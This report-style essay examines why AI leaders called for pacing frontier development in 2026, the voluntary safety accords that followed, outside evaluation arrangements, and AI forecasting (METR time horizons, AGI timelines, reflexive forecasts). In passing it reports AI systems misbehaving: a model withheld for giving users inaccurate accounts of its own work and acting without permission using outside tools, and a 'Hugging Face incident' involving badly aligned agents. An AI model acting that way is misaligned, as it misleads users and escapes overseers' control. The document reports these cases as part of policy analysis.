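In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could cause catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that each company let outside evaluators work inside it, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first of these steps.

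Within 24 hours the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him, according to Martin. Altman promised evaluators similar access to OpenAI and said that safety concerns would delay the company's share offering. AI shares fell the following week.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The next day Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and audits. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to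 allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limit on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

### What each explanation predicts

At least four explanations fit this burst of agreement, and they make different predictions about what people should have done before and after it:

| Explanation | What should be true if it is right |
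|---|---|
| New evidence reached everyone | People changed their minds when the evidence appeared, even against their own interests, and companies become more careful as worse evidence arrives |
| A threshold was crossed | People already held these views, and a small trigger released many of them at once |
| Companies were positioning themselves | They give up little, resist binding rules, and prefer measures that suit them or burden their rivals |
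| The statements created common knowledge | Companies move on to joint terms and checks, and slow down together but not alone |

The sociologist Mark Granovetter set out the theory behind the second explanation in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she joins in. A crowd of 100 might contain one person who will riot alone, one who will riot if one other person does, one who needs two others, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed one other needs two instead, the first rioter acts alone and nobody joins him. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as furious and the second as calm with one troublemaker, though their opinions are almost identical.

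*Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), by the economist Timur Kuran, explains where such thresholds come from. People often misrepresent what they want because they would lose friends or a job if they were honest. Kuran called this preference falsification. As more people speak out, doing so becomes less risky, so the next person dares to. Kuran used this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many of the people who took part. Unlike in an information cascade, people in Kuran's account don't have to learn anything new about the government, only that it is safer to say what they already think.

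The fourth explanation starts from the assurance game, in which each company would stop if it expected the others to. Two companies could both want to slow down and still race, because neither knows that the other wants to, or because each doubts that the other trusts it. A public statement can remove both doubts by making their wish to slow down common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, writing that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

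But a public statement works only if rivals believe it. In the earlier example with a hazard of 0.25, a firm should stop if it sees more than a 32% chance that its rival will stop too. Suppose its initial estimate is 20%, and a rival that would stop is certain to call for a slowdown. If 80% of the rivals that would keep racing also make the call, hearing it raises the firm's estimate only to 24%. The estimate passes 32% only if fewer than about 53% of those rivals make the call. Elon Musk signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause and incorporated xAI the same month. Executives who remember that have reason to give such calls little weight.

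### Why that weekend?

New evidence can explain why AI leaders were worried in September, but it does not easily explain why they all spoke within a day. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident had come out in late August, and their own companies' research had been speeding up for months. Nothing they learned between Friday and Sunday would have changed four executives' minds separately, so the trigger was almost certainly each other's statements or unannounced talks between them. Umoh reports that Altman, in an interview that weekend, suggested the leading companies were discussing collective action.

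The evidence may still have prepared them. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He argues that an extra year or two would be useful now because today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study. This specific argument explains why he opposed a pause then and supports a slowdown now, but it also suits his interests, since he spent those three years building a company.

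Preference falsification explains the executives' behaviour poorly. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed the 2023 statement about extinction, and two of them had said at Davos that they wished for a slower pace, so they had little left to hide about their fears. In September they went further and called for a slowdown to be organised now. A threshold could explain that step, since each might have needed to see a rival take it too.

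Employees had more to lose by speaking, so Kuran's theory fits them better. A letter published with more than a thousand names also spares each of them from going first. But the later signatures don't look like a surge. An early copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows 1,171 names on 29 July, the day after the letter came out, which was already about 84% of the September total. Only 215 more people signed in the following seven weeks, a period that included Pachocki's essay, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. If thousands of colleagues had been waiting for others to sign first, many should have signed in those weeks. Perhaps most people who wanted to sign had already heard about the letter before it was published, or the rest saw no point in adding their names once their bosses had spoken. Ilya Sutskever and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, appear near the top of the September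 list but not near the top of the July one, so a few prominent people seem to have joined late.

The best example of preference falsification concerns criticism of Anthropic. In November a mixed group, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, signed the MisAnthropic Statement, which urged people to stop regarding Anthropic as a safe company. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a claim by Dan Hendrycks, another signatory, that numerous AI safety groups had privately agreed but felt unable to sign "without risking relationships or future funding". This is exactly what Kuran described, but the evidence is second-hand and comes from a campaigner who has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals.

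### Did anything slow down?

Four days after Amodei's essay, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that no company had named a model that would arrive later because of it. Twelve days later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI scrapped the release of a model that had been due in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing hard tasks without help. However, it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more prone to going ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI gave up sales of a finished product, which a company that was only talking would not do.

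The decision is consistent with each explanation. OpenAI's staff acted on test results, as the first predicts. The announcement also came the evening before the White House accord, when looking careful was especially useful. And customers do not want an assistant that lies about its work, so a company with no interest in pacing might have held the model back as a bad product. Researchers would learn more if a developer wanted to give safety research time and so delayed a model that had passed its tests and would have sold well.

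OpenAI did not slow its research either when it shelved the model. It said it would concentrate on making future models safer, and expected them to be more capable. By 19 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases, and they probably did cause delays of some weeks that autumn.

Its rivals did not wait; *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and two new Google models, Hydrogen and Neon, among November's releases. Astra tied with Fable on one index of capabilities and trailed it by three points on another. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, so companies this close together have the least room for caution.

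A pause of sorts preceded the September calls. On 19 August Siegler compared the lack of new frontier models to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, though he noted that no formal agreement required it. The White House was then planning to vet frontier models before their wide release. Amodei's essay could not have caused the lull, because the essay came later. The lull ended with the release of GPT-6 Astra, two weeks after Siegler made his comparison.

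Launch dates are a poor measure of pace because the most capable models stay private for a while. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. METR measured progress more directly in its November assessment of Anthropic. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

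That finding rules out a return to the old speed, but Anthropic could still have slowed down. If it would otherwise have been moving at three times its old rate, cutting its speed by a third would leave it at twice the old rate. Amodei wrote that progress would "still seem fast". To tell whether a company is pacing, an evaluator would need evidence of what it chose not to do, such as how much computing power it moved from making models more capable to making them safer.

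The events after METR's report are the strongest result against the evidence explanation. METR's assessment was the kind of news that had alarmed Amodei in the summer, and it came from outsiders. Hashim and colleagues describe fears of catastrophe as higher than ever in the weeks that followed. Yet according to a *New York Times* article they quote, when some of Anthropic's staff asked whether the company should stop training better frontier models even without a guarantee from its competitors, Amodei rejected the idea, saying that Anthropic could pace itself without "shooting itself in the foot". Worse evidence made people more afraid but did not make the company willing to stop alone. A firm in an assurance game would behave this way, but so would a firm that had never meant to give anything up.

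### What outsiders can check

The promises of September were mostly about access and controls. By early December they stood as follows:

| Promise | Latest state |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: evaluators with employee-like access | A METR team has worked there since October and has published conclusions, with much of the evidence removed |
| OpenAI: similar access | A pilot with four outside groups began in November, with narrower access than Altman promised |
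| White House accord: monitoring teams and outside auditors | Due by 31 December 2026, with no date for audits to finish |
| White House accord: minimum internal standards | Due by 31 January 2027 |
| White House accord: review by an independent board committee | Companies "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |
| Limits on the rate of progress | None in the accord or the Paris Call |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the company's four assessors. They will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz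 (2026) praised the choice of assessors but noticed that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He suspects the company is retreating from that pledge to the accord's weaker promise, but hopes the pilot is a step towards keeping the pledge.

If he is right, the accord made it easier for OpenAI to do less. A common standard can make careless companies more careful, but it can also lead the most careful companies to do less, because a company that meets it can say it has done what everyone agreed to do.

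The common-knowledge explanation predicts that companies would move from statements to checks, and they did so within about two months. But the checks don't yet cover whether a company has slowed down, which is what each company needs to know about the others. Apollo or METR may be able to tell Anthropic that OpenAI's safeguards work, but they can't tell it that OpenAI has slowed down, because OpenAI hasn't committed to any particular speed of development.

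### The charge of self-interest

Critics make two separate accusations against the companies. The first is that pacing would protect the companies already in front. If every company has to move at the same speed, the leaders stay ahead. Rules also cost small companies proportionally more. An evaluation team costing $20 million a year would take 0.1% of a company's revenue if it earns $20 billion, but 20% if it earns $100 million. Amodei wrote, as reassurance, that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but a start-up could read this as a threat.

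The other accusation is that companies ask for rules in public and fight them in private. After Pachocki's essay, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote that technology companies had a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do "the very opposite". Bores had reason to be bitter, because Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had helped to fund Leading the Future, a political group that wants lighter regulation of AI and campaigned against Bores's run for Congress. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required safety plans for such models, arguing that the federal government should regulate them.

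Anthropic's record is different. It asked for changes to the same bill, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It backed a weaker California law in 2025 and gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The MisAnthropic Statement calls the regulation Anthropic lobbied for "self-serving". That could be true of any rule a company supports, so the charge needs an example of a rule that helped Anthropic without making AI safer.

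The signatories have a reasonable reply to the charge that they want regulation to keep competitors out. Amodei says that Anthropic has argued for regulation for years, even when critics accused it of hype or of trying to capture the regulators. He committed his own company to evaluators before asking governments to require them of others. The employees asked for tools that would restrain their own employers, and many own shares that would lose value if growth slowed. Sutskever added in his comment that the effort had to be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse", which suggests that he would not support a regulation merely because it hindered competitors.

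The planned share offerings do not settle the question either. A company about to sell shares would not normally tell investors that it should grow more slowly, and the market's reaction was costly. Altman even said he would postpone OpenAI's offering. But a warning can also promote the product, as Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview did, and disclosing a danger makes it harder for shareholders to sue over it later. Anthropic went public on 19 November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, so two months of talk about slowing down had not frightened investors away.

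It is too early to know what the companies lobbied for after September. American lobbyists' reports for the last quarter of 2026 are due in January 2027. Lobbyists have to name the bills they lobbied on for a company, but they don't have to say which side the company took.

### What governments did with the request

The July signatories had asked Washington to help build a way of slowing everyone down, but the accord it offered has companies report on themselves. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and Trump called it morally binding. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. None of these limits how fast a company may develop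 AI. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* notes that the accord mentions no penalties, and that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concludes that the United States is staying with self-regulation.

The administration did follow up after the signing ceremony. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that its AI task force adopted a charter in mid-October. The White House published the companies' deadlines on 3 December after a meeting with the task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

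Some of what Amodei proposed needs the government. He says certain kinds of coordination are "legally challenging", and competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking competition law even if their motive is safety. The lack of a joint slowdown by December therefore shows that public agreement alone was not enough to start one, but not that the leaders were insincere. Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma. If the companies are right, common knowledge will not help without enforcement.

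Others have started to offer enforcement. In October, *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) announced Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. Members of Congress have proposed new bills, and more members now want to ban AI that autonomously builds its own successors. On 18 November, California published a report, commissioned by its governor, that recommends giving the state power to "cap" such self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, says he will start working with legislators on the recommendations in January.

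### Which explanations survive

The simple version of the evidence explanation, in which each company looked at the facts and decided for itself, is inconsistent with the timing in September and the launches in November. But evidence probably explains why so many people were ready to listen to Amodei, and why the calls came in 2026 rather than 2024. Positioning alone is also hard to believe as an explanation, given a cancelled model, a postponed share offering and a resignation, though it fits the narrowing of OpenAI's pledge fairly well. The threshold explanation may be right about employees and safety groups, but most of the executives had little to reveal.

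The two remaining explanations are that leaders want to slow down but can't do so alone, and that they are willing to promise a slowdown because they expect nobody to hold them to it. Leaders of either kind would have praised Amodei's essay, signed a voluntary accord and launched new models in November, so those actions don't show which explanation is right. Both may be true, of different companies' leaders or of the same leader at different times.

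In 2027, companies' responses to a cap in California could distinguish between these explanations. If the cap bound every developer in the state, companies could no longer use the excuse that their American rivals won't stop. A company that wants a joint slowdown would likely support the cap or propose a better one that is just as strict. A company that was positioning itself would likely prefer a federal law, a later date, or a definition of self-improvement that excludes its own work.

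## How far AI development can be predicted

It is much easier to predict how many chips AI companies will own next year than how they would respond to a legal cap on development. Predictions about AI may cover the abilities of models on tests, the date of AGI, the decisions of companies and states, or inputs such as computing power. Forecasters have done best on computing power and seem to do worst on decisions. Nobody can yet check most of the dates they have predicted for AGI.

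### The record so far

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with many numerical predictions that could be checked later. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both co-wrote it, graded them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that computing power had grown mostly as predicted, although they thought no company had done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, from February 2025. They were very unsure about this because companies keep such figures secret. Across all the numerical predictions, they estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised that estimate to 75% in July.

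Two older sets of forecasts can also now be checked against what happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reviews predictions that Kokotajlo made in 2021. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 for experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments.

| Event | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% |
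| Best score on the same test by the end of 2025 (a survey of forecasters) | 88% | 81% |
| OpenAI's annual rate of revenue in 2025 (*AI 2027*) | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion (*AI 2027*) | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (2022 tournament) | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | July 2025 |
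| AI beats people at the board game Diplomacy (Kokotajlo, 2021) | 2025 | Late 2022 |
| America restricts chip exports to China (Kokotajlo, 2021) | Mid-2024 | Late 2022 |

The error on SWE-bench is larger than it looks, because the best score was already 72% when *AI 2027* came out. *AI 2027* predicted a rise of 13 points, and the score rose by 2.5. Forecasters expected too much of AI on this coding test but too little in mathematics and Diplomacy.

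The export controls are the only government decision in the table. Kokotajlo deserves credit for foreseeing them, but his date was off by more than a year and a half. Company decisions are hard to predict too. Levin and Maas badly underestimated what private companies would spend, and even the four big technology companies raised their own spending plans for 2026 by about 14% between January and October. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected thousands of political forecasts from experts, wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years ahead, which is about as far ahead as a forecast of what Beijing will do about AGI in 2031.

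### METR's trend

The most influential forecasts of AI's abilities start from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this is measured. METR pays professionals to do timed tasks in software, machine learning and computer security. It then fits a curve relating each model's success rate to task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

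In March 2025, the best AI models had a time horizon of about an hour, meaning they could complete about half of the tasks that take a human expert that long. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), at METR, found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using new and harder tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the best horizon of a public model at up to 27 hours. Extending the seven-month trend from March 2025 to November 2026 would have given a forecast of about seven hours. Growth was exponential, as expected, but the best horizon was up to almost four times the forecast.

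Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made a more careful attempt. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. In February METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she considered her forecast much too low and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. In November METR measured 27 hours, which is closer to her first forecast. That forecast may have been right, but the tasks have changed, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

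The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was similarly surprised. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel to forecast the longest time horizon an AI model would reach by the end of the year at 80% reliability, a stricter standard. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, about double the previous record.

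METR's measurements show the speed of progress more reliably than the level AI has reached. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a plausible error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, which is about four months of progress at the present speed. Multiplying the human time by a given factor also doesn't always make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

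A bigger problem with the trend is that it may not hold for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the chart-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at the present speed if AI were improving as quickly at messy work as at tidy tests. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the chart implied, which suggests a longer delay.

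METR has tested AI models on some tasks that need judgement, including designing evaluations for METR's staff to use. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the staff judged none of these evaluations good enough to use, but rated Claude Opus 5.5's work "borderline above the bar". A year earlier they had rated every model "clearly below". There are too few such tasks to fit a trend.

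Forecasters also have to convert a time horizon into a date for AGI. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, AI will complete tasks that take a person a working year (2,000 hours) by about September 2028. If the doubling time is seven months, AI will reach that point in the middle of 2030. But nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to count as AGI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) could not say what horizon would let a company replace even its programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

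### When forecasters expect AGI

The best-known current forecasts are about twenty years apart:

| Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
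| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | April–May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 | April–May 2026 |

The first two rows come from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and the others from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

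Different definitions explain some of the gap. The institute's definition requires AGI to be on sale, do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. More than half of the panel must also agree that it exists. AI could replace AI researchers years before it met all these conditions. But the second row of the table sets a higher standard of skill than the institute does, because it compares AI with the top experts in each field. Somebody who expects AI to reach that standard by 2028 is unlikely to expect a cheap version to take another twenty years to go on sale.

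The years 2050 and 2047 are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that condition, the experts' median would be somewhere in the later 2050s, which would widen the gap. Accounting for another difference would narrow it, because Lifland and colleagues' 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down much, whereas the institute's panellists could allow for regulation and pauses.

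The polling dates matter because a lot happened between May and November. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would replace human AI researchers before 2029. Three months later he thought it would probably happen in 2027, a shift of a year or more. If the panel's median moved by the same number of years, it would still be in the late 2040s. If the panel instead halved the remaining time, as Kokotajlo roughly did, the median would fall to about 2038. Such a large change is unlikely given the panel's record. Over the nine months to May 2026, three-quarters of the members who answered twice moved their forecasts of AI's impact by no more than one point on a ten-point scale.

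Even with generous allowances for definitions and dates, the forecasts differ by ten years or more, which must reflect real disagreement. The AI Futures Project expects AI to speed up AI research so much that the remaining obstacles are overcome quickly. Someone who expects progress to depend on slow experiments in thousands of occupations can accept all of METR's measurements and still forecast AGI in 2050.

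Anthropic forecast that powerful AI, its term for something close to AGI, would arrive by early 2027, which is now months away. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt tried to define this forecast precisely enough to check and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

### Do forecasters herd?

Forecasters often change their minds together. The average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, went from about 50 years until AGI to about 5 within five years, according to a graph reproduced by Forethought. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In November, all six people who wrote the group's update moved their forecasts to 2027.

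As with companies' budgets, this pattern could arise without any copying if forecasters react to the same news, and many do rely on the same evidence. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, for example, quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

Shared evidence can reduce the benefit of averaging forecasts as much as imitation can. Suppose each forecaster's date for AGI has a typical error of 10 years. If the errors are independent, the average of 16 forecasts has a typical error of only 2.5 years. If half of the variance in their errors comes from evidence they all use, the average has a typical error of 7.3 years, and even a thousand forecasters would only reduce it to 7.1. A large group that agrees because everyone trusts the same graph is therefore not much more reliable than a few of its members.

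There is some evidence against strong herding, in which experts copy one another's forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Experts who herded would disagree less, but nobody knows how much these experts would disagree if they had never heard each other's views.

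The November revision looks more like a cascade, because Lifland and colleagues were in the same position as firms that can see a rival's decision but not its research. Their most important evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. But METR could not publish most of the evidence behind its conclusions, and wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

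How far they should have moved depends on how often METR would mistakenly report such a large speed-up. Suppose the initial chance of one was 4%, and METR would report it 60% of the time if it were real. If METR would also report one 5% of the time when it wasn't real, its report raises the chance to 33%. If it would make that mistake only 1% of the time, the chance rises to 71%. Lifland and colleagues also used methods that rely less on METR's estimate, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. But several of these methods used Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

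The institute could test for imitation by showing the panel's median forecast to a random half of its members before asking all of them to forecast again. Both halves would have seen the same news, so any extra movement towards the median by the half who saw it would come from seeing what others thought.

Forecasters can also check their forecasts without waiting for AGI. Someone who expects to shorten her timeline next month should shorten it today, so a good forecaster's revisions should not keep moving the same way. Kokotajlo's timeline lengthened between 2023 and early 2026, according to Forethought, and then shortened in April, August and November. Three revisions in the same direction happen by chance a quarter of the time, so this is only weak evidence that he was reacting too slowly.

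### Forecasts that change their outcome

A forecast about AI can change the outcome it predicts, because the people who build, fund and regulate AI read it and may act on it. A forecast that changes its outcome in this way is called reflexive. An astronomer's forecast of an eclipse, by contrast, has no effect on the eclipse.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton gave the example of a false rumour that starts a run and ruins a sound bank. He used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" only for beliefs that start out false and become true because people act on them. He had already described the reverse in 1936, using Marx's prediction that workers would become poorer under capitalism. Socialists who spread the prediction helped workers to organise, which made it less accurate.

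A forecast that AGI will arrive soon may speed up development by attracting investors and engineers, which gives executives a reason to make one. It may also slow development by frightening governments into intervening. Vice-President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Lifland and colleagues want their latest forecast to be wrong, and argue that pausing or pacing frontier development is now extremely urgent because AI may soon replace AI researchers. If governments did intervene, nobody could tell whether the forecast had been right, because it was made on the assumption that they wouldn't.

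### Moore's law

The best-known example of a forecast that may have helped make itself come true is from the computer chip industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chips was doubling every year. He predicted that it would rise from about 60 to 65,000 by 1975, and he was roughly right. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling about every two years, and the industry kept close to that pace for decades.

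From the early 1990s, chip makers also planned around it. Their American trade association published a roadmap of how small the parts of a chip should be in each of the next 15 years and which problems engineers had to solve first, and the roadmap later became international. A company that makes chip-printing machines gains little from finishing a new one if the chemicals and inspection tools it needs are three years late. As in an assurance game, each supplier will invest if it expects the others to be ready, and the roadmap gave them all the same date to aim for.

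Moore called his law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep up. The industry also seems to have worked harder and harder to maintain that pace. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

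Sceptics can point out that the trend ran for more than 25 years before the first roadmap. Chip makers also had good reason to shrink transistors even without a forecast, because smaller ones were cheaper and faster. Technologies without a famous law show similar patterns. Béla Nagy and colleagues (2013) studied 62 technologies, from chemicals to solar panels, and found that costs often fell at a fairly steady exponential rate.

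In the late 1990s companies brought out new generations of chips about every two years, although the industry's roadmap had expected three. They seem to have used the roadmap not only to coordinate but also as an estimate of their competitors' pace, which they tried to beat. Moore's forecast probably did more to coordinate the industry than to make progress possible. Physical limits and cost eventually slowed progress despite the forecast. Intel's 10-nanometre chips arrived in large numbers in 2019, about three years late, and the industry had published its last roadmap under the old name in 2016.

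### A small model of a forecast

A simple equation shows how a forecast can affect the date of AGI. Suppose the public forecast is that AGI will arrive in *F* years, and it actually arrives in *A* years, where *A* = *a* + *bF*. Here *b* measures how people react to the forecast. An earlier forecast makes AGI arrive earlier if *b* is positive and later if *b* is negative. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

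If near forecasts attract investment, *a* might be 5 and *b* 0.5. A forecast of 20 years then produces AGI in 5 + 10 = 15 years. If near forecasts bring restraint, *a* might be 15 and *b* −0.5, and a forecast of 4 years produces AGI in 15 − 2 = 13 years. Now suppose forecasters notice their error and publish the new number, people react to that, and so on:

| | Investment (*a* = 5, *b* = 0.5) | Restraint (*a* = 15, *b* = −0.5) |
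|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 20 | 4 |
| Second forecast | 15 | 13 |
| Third forecast | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| Fourth forecast | 11.25 | 10.75 |
| Forecast that comes true | 10 | 10 |

The forecast that comes true is *a*/(1 − *b*), which is 10 in both cases. The forecasts approach it steadily in the first case and swing above and below it in the second. Forecasters who keep reversing themselves may therefore be responding sensibly to the effects of their own forecasts.

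The forecast of 4 years is wrong by 9 years and would score very poorly for accuracy, but it delayed AGI by three years compared with the accurate forecast of 10. A company that wants investment has a reason to exaggerate in the first case, as does a campaigner who wants delay in the second.

Reactions to a forecast also change how much news shifts it. Suppose a technical discovery reduces *a* by one year. If the reaction is investment, the correct forecast falls by two years, from 10 to 8, because the earlier date attracts more money. If the reaction is restraint, it falls by only eight months.

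In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it, as long as their reaction changes gradually with the forecast and the outcome stays within limits. AI policy may not change so gradually. For example, governments might impose strict controls if the forecast is below 6 years and do nothing otherwise. If AGI takes 12 years with controls and 4 without, any forecast below 6 years leads to AGI in 12 years and any other forecast leads to AGI in 4, so no single published number can be correct.

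There can also be more than one forecast that would come true if investors believed it. Suppose investors pay for enormous data centres only if the forecast is below 10 years, and AGI takes 6 years with the data centres and 15 without. A forecast of 6 years would come true if investors believed it, and so would a forecast of 15. Even a forecaster who knew everything about the technology could not tell which would happen without knowing which forecast investors would believe.

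In 2026 the investment effect seems to have been stronger than the restraint effect. Forecast timelines became shorter, and companies increased their spending plans by tens of billions of dollars. The restraint amounted to one cancelled model and some promises of audits. However, better AI models would have shortened timelines and attracted money even if investors had never read a forecast, so *b* could be smaller than these events suggest.

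### Trends and turning points

METR's data only partly support the claim, often made by forecasters, that trends are predictable even though turning points are not. Time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, but the rate of growth has changed repeatedly. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. By November 2026 it was about 110 days.

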